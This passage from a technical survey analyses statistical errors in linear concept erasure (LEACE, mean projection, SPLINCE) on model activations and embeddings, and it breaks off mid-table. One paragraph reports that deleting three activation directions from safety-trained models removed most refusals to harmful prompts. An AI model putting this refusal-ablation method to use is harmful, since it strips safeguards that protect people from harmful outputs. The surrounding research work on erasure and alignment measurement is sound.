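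Variance estimates are affected more. An estimated variance has a relative error of $\sqrt{(\kappa-1)/n}$, where the kurtosis $\kappa$ is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Gaussian data have $\kappa=3$, which gives $\sqrt{2/n}$. A component present in one random token out of 512 has a kurtosis of about 510, so estimating its variance to the same relative error takes roughly 250 times as many examples as for Gaussian data.

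If each excerpt contributes exactly one first token, this random error disappears, but the variance along $u$, and therefore the covariance, then depends on the chosen excerpt length. The sink adds a quarter as much variance with 2,048 tokens per excerpt as with 512. Steering datasets that keep only the last token of each prompt contain no first tokens, unless a prompt is a single token long.

Whitening divides by the standard deviation, which along $u$ comes mostly from one token in 512. After whitening, the ordinary tokens have a variance far below 1 along $u$, and any part of the concept that lies along $u$ gets almost no weight in LEACE's $q$.

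Very large values also cause rounding errors. Suppose a coordinate is 1,000 at each first token and about 1 everywhere else. Over $2^{22}$ tokens split into excerpts of 512, its squares add up to about 8.2 billion. Near that total, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 512 apart, so adding the square of an ordinary value doesn't change the sum. 64-bit sums avoid this problem.

Some researchers leave the unusual tokens out. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) computes correlations between neurons over 100 million tokens from the Pile, in 512-token excerpts, and excludes padding, beginning-of-sequence and newline tokens. This is reasonable for describing ordinary tokens, but an edit fitted this way can behave badly on the excluded ones. The fitted covariance has little variance along $u$, so $q$ may have a large component there, and the edit would then move a sink token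 very far. Skipping the same tokens when applying the edit is safer.

Kim and colleagues tested how sinks affect the spectrum in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. They compared the attention output before and after the gate on 16 texts of 512 tokens. After the gate, less of the variance lay above the Marchenko–Pastur edge, the leading direction overlapped less with the sinks, and the effective rank was higher. They defined effective rank using entropy and computed the covariance between tokens instead of coordinates. For the same data matrix, the two covariances have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to a constant factor, so the variance is also concentrated in the covariance between coordinates. For their main measurements, they first scaled every coordinate to the same variance, so a few large-scale coordinates do not explain the result.

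### Measured spectra

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) plots covariance eigenvalues for four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The eigenvalues fall steeply at first, then level off into a long tail of small, nearly constant values. Zang and colleagues describe the tail as dominated by noise, but they add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance before computing the eigenvalues, which alone would produce a flat floor wherever the sample variance is close to zero. The plots are therefore good evidence that a few directions dominate, but they provide only weak evidence about the size of the small variances, which the inverse of the covariance depends on.

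In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) varied the sample size when comparing a base model with its safety-trained version. Nakamura gave both models the same harmful requests and recorded the difference between their activations at the last token of the prompt. Researchers usually give only the trained version a chat template, the markers around a user's message, so the difference also contains the effect of the formatting. Giving both models the same template reduced the measured rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9.

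Nakamura defines rank as the number of components needed to capture 95% of the total squared length of these differences, without subtracting their mean. In a middle layer of each model the results were:

| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 12 |
| 100 | 16 | 22 |
| 200 | 17 | 24 |

The count cannot exceed the number of prompts, but it stays far below that limit and hardly grows from 100 to 200 prompts. Nakamura concludes that the signal, not the sample size, determines the rank.

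That holds for the uncentred differences in these two layers, but not for a covariance. Most of the squared length lies along a single shared direction, the mean difference between the two models. After subtracting the mean, Nakamura needed 76 to 80 components at 200 prompts, averaged over layers, and did not repeat the count with fewer prompts. In a late layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, even the uncentred count may not have settled. It was 49 on the full sample but averaged 36 in bootstrap resamples, which contain only about 126 distinct prompts each.

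A sample of 200 can still be enough to find directions that affect a model's behavior. Nakamura deleted the top three directions from the safety-trained models' activations and tested the models on 100 new harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama, while deleting three random directions changed the refusal rate by at most three percentage points. In Llama, the order of the eigenvalues was a poor guide to importance, since deleting the second direction alone had almost no effect.

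But 200 examples give no information about the variance in at least 3,896 of 4,096 dimensions, so they cannot rule out a long tail. A spectrum with a long tail can have a low effective rank by one definition and a high one by another. For the eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ used earlier, the trace is only 8.9 times the largest eigenvalue, but it takes about 2,600 components to capture 95% of the variance. A sample of 200 could show at most 200 components.

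### Which errors a low effective rank reduces

The earlier formulas show that a low effective rank reduces the relative error of the covariance matrix as a whole, but not the error of its inverse or, for a fixed total variance, the expected error of a mean difference. A low measured rank therefore does not justify fitting an unregularised LEACE edit on fewer examples.

When a sink causes the low effective rank, even the improvement in the covariance estimate is misleading. Suppose the ordinary tokens in the illustration above have an effective rank of 10, and adding the sink lowers it to 1.5. Koltchinskii and Lounici's formula then gives a relative error about 2.6 times smaller, but the absolute error is about 7.6 times larger because it is proportional to the square root of the product of the trace and the largest eigenvalue. The formula also assumes light tails, so the true error would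 be even larger with sinks at random positions.

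## How much of an erased concept remains in new data?

After erasure, the part of the true mean difference $\delta$ that does not lie along the estimate $\hat\delta$ stays in the activations. How well a linear classifier trained on new examples can detect this remaining part depends on the number of examples per dimension and, for a strongly encoded concept, on almost nothing else.

### The remaining separation

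Suppose the two classes are equally common and Gaussian, with the same within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$. After whitening with the true $\Sigma_W$, a step that only simplifies the calculation, the class means are a distance $D$ apart, where

$$D^2=\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta .$$

The best linear classifier puts its threshold halfway between the means, $D/2$ standard deviations from each, so its accuracy is $\Phi(D/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. At $D=4$ this is 98%.

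After erasure, a linear classifier can use only scores that do not change along $\hat\delta$. In whitened coordinates, these scores correspond to directions perpendicular to the whitened $\hat\delta$, so the largest remaining separation is $D\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the whitened true and estimated mean differences. The eraser's covariance estimate does not affect this maximum, because a newly fitted classifier can undo its effect. Mean projection and LEACE therefore leave the same amount of linearly readable signal if they use the same $\hat\delta$.

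With $n$ independent examples, the whitened estimate has an error of variance $4/n$ in each of the $d$ coordinates. The expected squared length of the error is

$$e=\frac{4d}{n}.$$

Almost all of this error is perpendicular to the true difference, so $\cos^2\theta\approx D^2/(D^2+e)$, and the remaining squared separation is

$$D_{\text{res}}^2\approx\frac{D^2e}{D^2+e},\qquad \text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{res}}}{2}\right).$$

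For example, if $d=4{,}096$ and $n=d$, then $e=4$. With $D=4$, the remaining squared separation is $64/20=3.2$, and the best linear classifier has an accuracy of $\Phi(0.89)=0.81$ on new data. The table gives this accuracy for other cases.

| $D$ | Before erasure | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=d$ | $n=10d$ | $n=100d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
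| 6 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

With 1,000 examples, the eraser barely weakens the concept. From about $10d$ examples on, $D_{\text{res}}^2$ is close to $4d/n$, regardless of the original separation. The more general limit that He and colleagues derive is $(d-1)/(n\,p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the share of examples with the concept. If only 5% have it, the factor of 4 becomes 21, and the eraser needs about five times as many examples as when half do.

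The best linear classifier's accuracy falls slowly towards chance as the number of examples used for erasure grows. At $d=4{,}096$ and $D=4$, reducing it to 60% takes about 63,000 independent examples, 55% takes 258,000, and 51% takes 6.5 million. If the 4.2 million tokens that Belrose and colleagues used were independent, the classifier would reach about 51% at this width. For a label that applies to whole texts, with a within-text correlation of 0.1 in every direction, the same tokens are equivalent to about 20,400 independent examples, and the accuracy rises to 67%.

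A lemma in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) supports the dependence on $d/n$. For jointly Gaussian data with equal variances, the error of an estimated cross-covariance is, with high probability, at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The lemma also shows that if only $s$ coordinates carry the concept, and each carries enough of it, discarding small entries of the estimate identifies those coordinates, and the number of examples needed grows with $s\log d$ instead of $d$. This does not help when the mean difference is spread over thousands of coordinates.

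### A low effective rank does not help

The accuracy of a mean difference in the original coordinates depends on the total variance, so a few hundred examples can be enough. But that accuracy is a poor guide to how well erasure works. For example, if the eigenvalues are $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ at $d=4{,}096$ and the concept lies along the 18th eigenvector with $D=4$, the total variance is 10 times the squared length of $\delta$. With 1,970 examples, the typical cosine between $\hat\delta$ and $\delta$ is 0.99, but $e$ is 8.3 and the best linear classifier still reaches 88% accuracy after erasure.

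The error in $\hat\delta$ is about $2/\sqrt n$ standard deviations in every direction, because it shrinks in proportion to the noise in low-variance directions. A classifier that weights each direction by its inverse variance adds up these small errors across thousands of directions. Only directions along which the activations never vary add nothing to the total. If there are any, the rank of the covariance replaces $d$ in the formula.

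### Classifiers trained on few examples

The best linear classifier is a theoretical limit. A real one has to find the remaining difference in its own training data, where it faces the same kind of sampling error. Suppose it estimates the difference from $m$ new examples and somehow knows the true covariance. Its accuracy is then about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{D_{\text{res}}^2}{2\sqrt{D_{\text{res}}^2+4d/m}}\right).$$

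With $D=4$, $d=4{,}096$ and $m=2{,}000$, an eraser fitted on $n=d$ examples leaves 68% accuracy instead of 81%, and one fitted on $10d$ examples leaves 53% instead of 62%. A weak test can therefore make an eraser look better than it is.

Jin and colleagues ran a simulation that can check this reasoning. They drew vectors with 1,024 independent Gaussian coordinates and labelled each by whether its first coordinate was positive. They fitted mean projection on $n$ examples, trained a logistic regression on 2,000 new ones, and tested it on another 2,000. They scored the regression by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random example with the concept above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

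The label comes from thresholding the first coordinate, so the classes are not Gaussian and the formula changes slightly. If the classifier's score has correlation $\rho$ with that coordinate, its AUROC is $\tfrac12+\tfrac2\pi\arcsin(\rho/\sqrt2)$. For a classifier that uses the estimated difference in means, $\rho^2$ is $\sin^2\theta$ times the squared cosine between the estimated and the true remaining difference.

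| Examples for the eraser | Measured AUROC | Predicted, 2,000 training examples | Predicted, best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 4,000 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The prediction has no fitted constants and is within 0.02 of the measured value in every row except the first. It is too low in that row, probably because logistic regression uses a strong signal better than a plain difference of means does.

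In the simulation, the concept occupies exactly one direction, so projecting out the true direction would remove it. The AUROC of 0.75 after one edit is due to sampling error alone. Jin and colleagues warn against taking such a signal as evidence that the concept has further directions to delete.

### Measurements on real embeddings

Few published tests of LEACE report the number of fitting examples, the number of dimensions and the performance of a linear classifier trained on separate data. Two that report all three are consistent with the formula. Jin and colleagues took features from V-JEPA2, a video model from Meta, and erased information about whether a hand is touching an object. They used the datasets 100DOH and TouchMoment, with separate source videos for fitting the eraser, training the classifier and testing it. He and colleagues erased facial attributes from the embeddings of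 four image models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Each part of their data contains different people, and their splits leave about 93,000 images for fitting each eraser.

| Data | $d$ | $n$ | $d/n$ | Measured linear AUROC | Predicted, best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100DOH | 1,024 | 100 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100DOH | 1,024 | 6,000 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| TouchMoment | 1,024 | 100 | 10 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
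| TouchMoment | 1,024 | 4,000 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| CelebA | 768 | 93,000 | 0.008 | 0.54–0.55 | 0.55–0.58 |

The predictions for the video features take $D$ from the AUROC before erasure, 0.885 and 0.944. Jin and colleagues measured those values in a different split, so the match at 100 examples is partly luck. Still, erasers fitted on 100 examples clearly did almost nothing. At the larger sample sizes, the measured values fall below the limit, as expected for a classifier with limited training data. The CelebA prediction is 0.55 for an attribute that half the images have and 0.58 for one that a tenth have. It treats the images as independent, although many show the same person.

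Jin and colleagues used a shrunken covariance for their LEACE edits. Shrinkage does not change $\hat\delta$, so it does not change the limit either.

### What happens to the fitting data

Researchers often fit the eraser on their whole dataset, then test or publish the erased version. The guarantee holds exactly on these examples, but fitting the eraser on them also makes them statistically dependent on one another. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, shows that a classifier tested by cross-validation on such a dataset scores below chance at predicting the erased concept.

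The theorem concerns mean projection and a classifier that assigns an example to the class with the nearer mean. After the projection, both class means are the same point $c$. Leaving one example out moves its class mean away from it, while the other class mean stays at $c$. The example is then closer to the other class mean, so the classifier gets it wrong, unless the example lies exactly at $c$, which gives a tie. In Johansson's experiments with mean projection, the accuracy of this leave-one-out test was always exactly zero. The proof uses only the equality of the class means, so it also applies to LEACE.

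Larger test folds give the same effect in a weaker form. Suppose each fold holds out $h$ of the $n$ examples, with the same share of each class as the whole set. Because the class means of the whole set are equal, the mean differences in the two parts must cancel:

$$\hat\delta_{\text{train}}=-\frac{h}{n-h}\,\hat\delta_{\text{test}} .$$

The training difference gives a classifier exactly the wrong direction for the held-out fold. If all directions have equal variance, the classifier's accuracy on that fold is about $\Phi(-\sqrt{d/h})$. With 32 folds, this is 4% at $n=10d$ and 29% at $n=100d$.

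The same eraser can produce very different test results. With $D=4$ and $n=10d$, a linear classifier scores 50% if it is trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser, 4% if it is cross-validated on that data, and up to 62% on new data. Only the last figure measures how much of the concept remains in the population.

Johansson's other experiments used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method that trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats. They used positive and negative product reviews, represented by weighted word counts with 1,024 features or by 768-dimensional BERT embeddings. In 32-fold cross-validation, accuracy on the word counts fell to zero almost immediately. Accuracy on the BERT embeddings took more iterations to fall, especially for larger datasets. INLP's first projection does not usually make the class means equal, which may explain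 the slower fall.

An erased example's nearest neighbour also tended to have the opposite label, especially when there were many more dimensions than examples. Johansson used this pattern to recover the labels by applying an anti-clustering algorithm, which forms groups whose members are as different as possible. With two groups, it often reproduced the original labels perfectly when $d$ was much larger than $n$. It could do so even when the data were random noise unrelated to the labels, because the projection itself had added information about the labels.

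For mean projection and LEACE, one can recover the labels without a search when $n\le d$ and the original activations are linearly independent. Erasure then creates exactly one linear relation among the edited activations $x_i'$:

$$\sum_i w_i x_i'=0,\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}1/n_1 & \text{with the concept}\\ -1/n_0 & \text{without it.}\end{cases}$$

Anyone who has the edited activations can solve for the weights $w_i$, whose signs separate the two classes. The signs don't show which class is which, but if the classes differ in size, the magnitudes of the weights may.

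Comparisons between whole groups can miss all of this. Johansson used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between the distributions of positive and negative reviews. This distance fell steadily over the iterations, while the arrangement of individual examples became more informative about the labels.

Johansson's remedy is to fit the projection on a separate set of examples and apply it to the rest, so that the edited examples no longer depend on one another through the fit. The edited examples are then new data for the eraser, so they are subject to the sampling error derived above. Fitting on the published data instead removes the overall linear signal from those data but can expose their labels. This choice does not arise when editing a running model, because its future inputs are new anyway. Johansson notes that the problem is also small if the edited data are used only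 to train another model. The risk comes from publishing them as anonymised data or running statistical analyses that assume independent examples.

### Nonlinear leakage

The signal that a linear classifier can use disappears as $n$ grows, but differences between the classes other than their means remain however many examples one uses. For example, if both classes have mean 0 along some direction but standard deviations of 1 and 2, no linear classifier under the guardedness theorem beats a constant guess. But a rule that assigns values farther than 1.36 from zero to the second class is right 66% of the time.

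On CelebA, linear classifiers barely beat chance after LEACE, but small neural networks given the same embeddings reached an average AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the image model. Fitting LEACE on more data would bring the linear classifiers' AUROC closer to 0.5 but would leave the neural networks' AUROC almost unchanged.

The amount of nonlinear signal LEACE leaves varies by concept. In the language-model tests in *MANCE*, even after the additional covariance projection, a small neural network identified gender 14.8 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority class. For the safety of a response, the margin was 11.5 points. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the network's accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for the majority guess, so the closed-form edits had removed practically everything this network could find.

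Sampling error in the mean difference is unlikely to explain the first two margins. The eraser and the network used the same training split, and LEACE made the class means equal on that split, so the network had no linear difference to learn. The full MANCE method, which repeatedly trains a nonlinear classifier and edits the activations against it, lowered the margins to 1.0 and 0.2 points. Those figures come from one type of network, so other types might still recover the concept.

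### Conditional leakage

Linear signal about the erased concept can also remain within subgroups, even with a perfect estimate of the mean difference. He and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the concept correlates with another property that stays linearly readable.

Their main example uses chest X-rays. The embeddings should support the diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose that, both with and without a tube, a linear score averages one unit higher when a pneumothorax is present. The difference in diagnoses alone would then make images with a tube score $0.88-0.11=0.77$ units higher on average. Erasure requires equal averages with and without a tube, so images with a tube must score 0.77 units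 lower on average than other images with the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use that shift to detect the tube.

To separate this effect from sampling error, He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same embeddings that would be released and trained the classifier on other patients. Logistic regression still detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.56 among images without pneumothorax and 0.53 among those with it. The shift of 0.77 units did not produce a high AUROC here, partly because erasure also weakened the linear signal for the diagnosis. Neural networks detected tubes better, with an average AUROC of 0.74 within the two groups.

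TC-LEACE, the alternative from He and colleagues, removes the mean difference within each diagnosis instead of the overall one. In the same test, it brought the linear AUROCs to 0.50 and 0.48. By design, it leaves the overall association in place, so tube status remains partly predictable from the diagnosis. It also preserved more of the diagnostic signal. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on separate patients, a linear classifier for pneumothorax had an AUROC of 0.91 on the original embeddings, 0.73 after LEACE and 0.87 after TC-LEACE.

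But TC-LEACE has to estimate a mean difference in each subgroup, which brings the sampling error back. Only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and the space has 768 dimensions. On new patients without pneumothorax, logistic regression detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.65 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.61 after LEACE. Even 0.65 probably understates the remaining signal, because the classifier had only about 25 such images to learn from.

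## How much else does an eraser disturb when the covariance is poorly estimated?

An eraser with a poor covariance estimate still removes the estimated mean difference, but it moves activations along that direction by the wrong amounts. For a two-valued concept, the expected damage has a known formula, because radar engineers and financial statisticians have already solved the same estimation problem.

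### Least variance under one constraint

Two-valued LEACE subtracts $\delta\,q^\top(x-\mu)$ from each activation. Because $q^\top\delta=1$, its average squared change splits into two parts:

$$\|\delta\|^2\,q^\top\Sigma q=p(1-p)\,\|\delta\|^2+\|\delta\|^2\,q^\top\Sigma_W q .$$

The first part is the change that EleutherAI's eraser with known labels makes, which is the smallest change that equalises the class means. The second part, collateral distortion, arises because LEACE has to estimate the label from the activation, so it moves examples of the same class by different amounts. In the earlier four-point example, the first part is 1, and the collateral distortion is 0 for LEACE, 1 for mean projection and 4 for the covariance with the wrong sign.

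LEACE therefore minimises $q^\top\Sigma_Wq$ subject to $q^\top\delta=1$. *A short overview of adaptive multichannel filters SNR loss analysis* (Besson, 2021) describes the same problem for an array of radar sensors. The sensor readings are combined with weights $w$ that minimise the output power $w^\top\Sigma w$ while passing a known signal $v$ at full strength, so that $w^\top v=1$. In finance, *Estimation of the Global Minimum Variance Portfolio in High Dimensions* (Bodnar, Parolya and Schmid, 2014) covers the portfolio with the smallest variance whose weights add up to 1, which makes $v$ a vector of ones. All three problems have the solution $\Sigma^{-1}v/(v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v)$, where $v=\delta$ and $\Sigma=\Sigma_W$ for LEACE, and in practice all three need an estimate of $\Sigma$.

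### The inflation factor

Suppose the mean difference is known and the within-class covariance comes from $n$ independent Gaussian examples. After whitening with the true covariance, the estimated direction is proportional to $(1,-\hat b)$, and by the earlier regression argument the error $\hat b$ has an expected squared length of $(d-1)/(n-d)$. The variance of the score is $1+\|\hat b\|^2$ times the minimum, so the collateral distortion on new data grows on average by the factor

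$$1+\frac{d-1}{n-d}=\frac{n-1}{n-d}.$$

If the class means also come from the sample, $n-2$ replaces $n$. The factor does not depend on the covariance or on how strongly the activations encode the concept.

This is the Reed–Mallett–Brennan result from radar. Besson derives it for complex Gaussian data, where the factor is $n/(n-d+1)$. Radar engineers usually quote it as the rule of thumb that an array loses half its signal-to-noise ratio with about two samples per sensor.

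The collateral distortion measured on the fitting sample is instead too small, by a factor of $(n-d+1)/n$ on average, because the formula gives the $q$ with the least variance in that sample. The table shows both factors for $d=4{,}096$. The last column gives the total change when the two classes are equally common and their means are $D=4$ within-class standard deviations apart.

| Examples | Collateral distortion on the fitting sample | Collateral distortion on new data | Total change on new data |
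|---|---|---|---|
| 4,506 ($1.1d$) | 0.09 | 11 | 3.0 |
| 8,192 ($2d$) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 40,960 ($10d$) | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 409,600 ($100d$) | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

All values are relative to LEACE with the exact covariance. At $n=2d$, the collateral distortion measured on the fitting sample is a quarter of its true value. The total change grows much less than the collateral distortion, because most of the total is change that erasure requires. For a weakly encoded concept, most of the change is collateral, so the total grows by nearly the same factor as the collateral distortion.

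The formula is exact only for independent Gaussian examples, but the factor is about the same size for many non-Gaussian ones. Bodnar and colleagues prove that it approaches $1/(1-d/n)$ when $d$ and $n$ grow together, for any data of the form $\Sigma^{1/2}z$ where $z$ has independent coordinates with slightly more than four finite moments. This result is not a safe guide when the examples are tokens, because tokens from the same text are not independent and attention sinks produce very heavy tails.

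Cheng, Chen and Song (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Beamforming Under Finite Training*, prove that when nothing is known about a Gaussian covariance, no rule for choosing the weights has a smaller worst-case loss than the plain sample inverse, to first order in $1/n$. The worst case is over covariances close to the true one, and the theorem holds for fixed $d$ and large $n$. It does not rule out a better rule when $n$ is not much larger than $d$, or when the covariance has a known structure. For example, for a regularly spaced array with $K$ separate sources of interference, the first-order loss is at most $K/n$ instead of about $d/n$.

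The mean difference and the covariance should come from the same examples. In LEACE, the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ contains the term $p(1-p)\hat\delta\hat\delta^\top$, which cancels from $q$. The cancellation fails if $\delta$ comes from one dataset and $\hat\Sigma$ from another in which the concept also varies. Besson derives the resulting loss for an array whose training samples contain the signal, and finds that its excess over the minimum is larger by a factor of $1+p(1-p)D^2$. With $D=4$ and equal classes this factor is 5, so at $n=2d$ the collateral distortion would be about six times the minimum instead of twice, even if $\delta$ were exact. The formula assumes that the signal's strength is Gaussian, so it is approximate for a two-valued label.

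### When mean projection disturbs less

Mean projection needs no covariance, so it avoids this inflation. Its collateral distortion is the within-class variance along $\delta$. Relative to LEACE with the exact covariance, that is

$$\kappa=\frac{(\delta^\top\Sigma_W\delta)(\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta)}{\|\delta\|^4},$$

which is never below 1. Unregularised LEACE disturbs more than mean projection when $n/(n-d)>\kappa$. For $n$ above $d$, this means

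$$n<\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-1}\,d .$$

| Where the mean difference lies ($d=4{,}096$) | $\kappa$ | LEACE disturbs more below |
|---|---|---|
| Along a single eigenvector | 1 | any sample size |
| Mostly along directions of similar variance | 1.1 | 45,000 |
| Spread evenly over eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\dots$ | 4.4 | 5,300 |
| Spread evenly, half the variances 1 and half 100 | 25.5 | 4,260 |

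LEACE gains the most when $\delta$ has components along directions of very different variance, because it can then use the low-variance directions to detect the concept. In that case, even a poor covariance estimate is better than none, as long as $n$ is somewhat above $d$.

Experiments on real models favour LEACE. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from BERT embeddings of short biographies, using about 256,000 training examples, or 333 per embedding dimension. They compared LEACE with SAL, which is equivalent to mean projection when the concept has two values. When they did not refit the last layer, accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 81.3% to 78.4% after SAL and to 81.1% after LEACE.

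Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of a language model and measured how well it still predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA-7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. A predictor based only on token frequencies would score 2.90. Deleting random directions had no measurable effect. Their version of SAL also lacked the constant term that preserves the mean, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariance.

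Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared the two methods on BERT for three grammatical properties. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before erasure:

| Erased property | Values | Accuracy after mean projection | Accuracy after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 41 | 79.5% | 86.8% |
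| Fine part of speech | 45 | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 86.9% | 90.2% |

They call the methods highly comparable and recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute. But a difference of 3 to 7 points seems large enough to matter when the aim is to attribute the drop in accuracy to the erased property alone.

None of these experiments varies the number of examples, so the crossover at small $n$ remains a prediction.

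### Fewer examples than dimensions

With $n\le d$, LEACE has to use the pseudoinverse. If the fitted activations are in general position, a linear score can then match any labels exactly. LEACE's score is the least-squares fit to the labels, so for every fitted example

$$\hat q^\top(x_i-\hat\mu)=z_i-p .$$

The edit becomes $x_i'=x_i-(z_i-p)\hat\delta$, which is exactly the edit that uses the true label. Measured on the fitting data, collateral distortion is zero.

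New activations do not get this treatment. Take five dimensions and four examples:

- with the concept: $(2,1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,-1,0,0,0)$
- without it: $(-1,0,1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,-1,0,0)$

The overall mean is zero and $\hat\delta=(2,0,0,0,0)$. The pseudoinverse gives $\hat q=(0.5,-0.5,0,0,0)$. Its score is exactly $0.5$ for both examples with the concept and $-0.5$ for both without it, so the edit shifts their first coordinates by $-1$ and $+1$ respectively. The second coordinate gets a weight because the first two coordinates happened to rise and fall together in the pair with the concept.

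A new activation with the concept, $(1,2,0,0,0)$, would score $-0.5$. The eraser would therefore move it as if it lacked the concept, to $(2,2,0,0,0)$, which is further in the direction of the concept. Mean projection would move it to $(0,2,0,0,0)$. If every coordinate has an independent within-class variance of 1, the fitted eraser's collateral distortion on new data is 2, compared with 1 for mean projection.

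In general $\hat q$ is perpendicular to every within-class deviation in the sample. If all true within-class variances are equal and the data are Gaussian, the collateral distortion on new data is on average

$$\frac{d-2}{d-n}$$

times that of mean projection with the same $\hat\delta$. At $d=4{,}096$ this is 1.3 with 1,000 examples, 2.0 with 2,000 and 43 with 4,000. Like the pseudoinverse itself, the edit gets worse with more examples until $n$ passes $d$.

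The pseudoinverse is least useful when the variances are equal, because mean projection is then already the best edit. When a few directions account for most of the variance, a small sample is enough to find them. Since $\hat q$ avoids those directions, the pseudoinverse can beat mean projection even at $n<d$.

### Concepts with many values

The cross-covariance for a concept with $k$ values has rank up to $k-1$, but the true rank may be lower. If the means of 100 values all lie in a three-dimensional space, an eraser with exact statistics deletes three directions. In a sample, every class mean has random error, so the estimated cross-covariance has rank 99, and LEACE deletes 96 extra directions that don't carry the concept.

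More data does not solve this problem. LEACE completely deletes any direction whose estimated covariance with the label is not exactly zero. In whitened coordinates, the average squared change equals the number of deleted directions. That number would be 3 with exact statistics, but it is about 99 with any finite sample large enough to make the whitening accurate.

For a concept with few values, the damage is small. Directions that come from sampling noise are roughly random in whitened coordinates, so deleting 96 of them at $d=4{,}096$ removes about 2.3% of the total variance on average. A control experiment by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, who deleted random directions from BERT's 768 dimensions, gives an idea of the effect on behaviour. Accuracy stayed within half a point of 94.1% after 12 to 45 deletions, but was 90.2% after 240 and about 5% after 765 or more, when at most three dimensions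 were left.

An eraser can remove all the information in the activations when the concept has more possible values than the activations have dimensions, $d$. The identity of the previous token, for example, has tens of thousands of possible values. With enough examples, the estimated cross-covariance would have rank $d$, and the eraser would replace every activation with the overall mean.

In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) construct a small example in which exact erasure removes the whole embedding even when there is no sampling error. They want to know what a medical model learns from raw data beyond the features doctors use, so they remove those features from the model's embedding. In the example, the embedding has four independent factors, whose correlations with the corresponding doctors' features are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and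 0.3. All four correlations are nonzero, so the cross-covariance has full rank and exact erasure removes all four factors, including the two that the doctors' features barely capture.

Their alternative, shared canonical component removal, whitens both sets of features and deletes only directions whose correlation reaches a threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, it removes the first two factors and keeps the others. But the result is not linearly guarded, because a linear predictor can still use the weaker correlations.

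A high enough threshold can also screen out directions that come from sampling noise. A linear fit to a label unrelated to the activations has an expected squared correlation of about $d/n$ on the fitting sample. Without regularisation, noise therefore produces correlations of about 0.32 at $n=10d$ and 0.1 at $n=100d$. When $n\le d$, they equal 1, so no threshold can separate a real direction from a spurious one. Tello Ayala and colleagues regularise both covariances before whitening, which lowers these correlations.

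### SPLINCE and the cost of a second constraint

LEACE minimises the average change to activations without regard to what they are used for. If professors in a dataset are mostly men, deleting the direction for gender also deletes much of the signal for the profession. Holstege and colleagues propose SPLINCE, also called SPLICE, an eraser that removes the concept $z$ while keeping the covariance between the activations and a task label $y$:

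$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,z)=0,\qquad P\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)=\mathrm{Cov}(x,y).$$

SPLINCE uses the map with the smallest average squared change among those that satisfy both conditions. If both labels are binary, this map again has the form $P=I-\delta q^\top$. The vector $q$ must still satisfy $q^\top\delta=1$, but now also $q^\top\tau=0$, where $\tau$ is the mean difference for the task.

Even with exact statistics, the extra constraint multiplies the smallest possible average squared change by $1/(1-r^2)$, where $r$ is the cosine between $\delta$ and $\tau$ after whitening. This factor is 1.3 at $r=0.5$ and 5.3 at $r=0.9$. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that prioritizing the task covariance can distort the embeddings.

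Sampling error also makes the edit remove part of the true task direction, because the fit guarantees $q^\top\hat\tau=0$ only for the estimated direction $\hat\tau$. Some concept signal remains after erasure for the same reason. When $n\le d$ and the activations are in general position, the estimated $r$ equals the sample correlation between the two labels, so it doesn't depend on the activations. If the labels are uncorrelated in the sample, SPLINCE and LEACE give the same edit.

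Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE at very different sample sizes:

| Task | Fitting examples | $d$ | $d/n$ |
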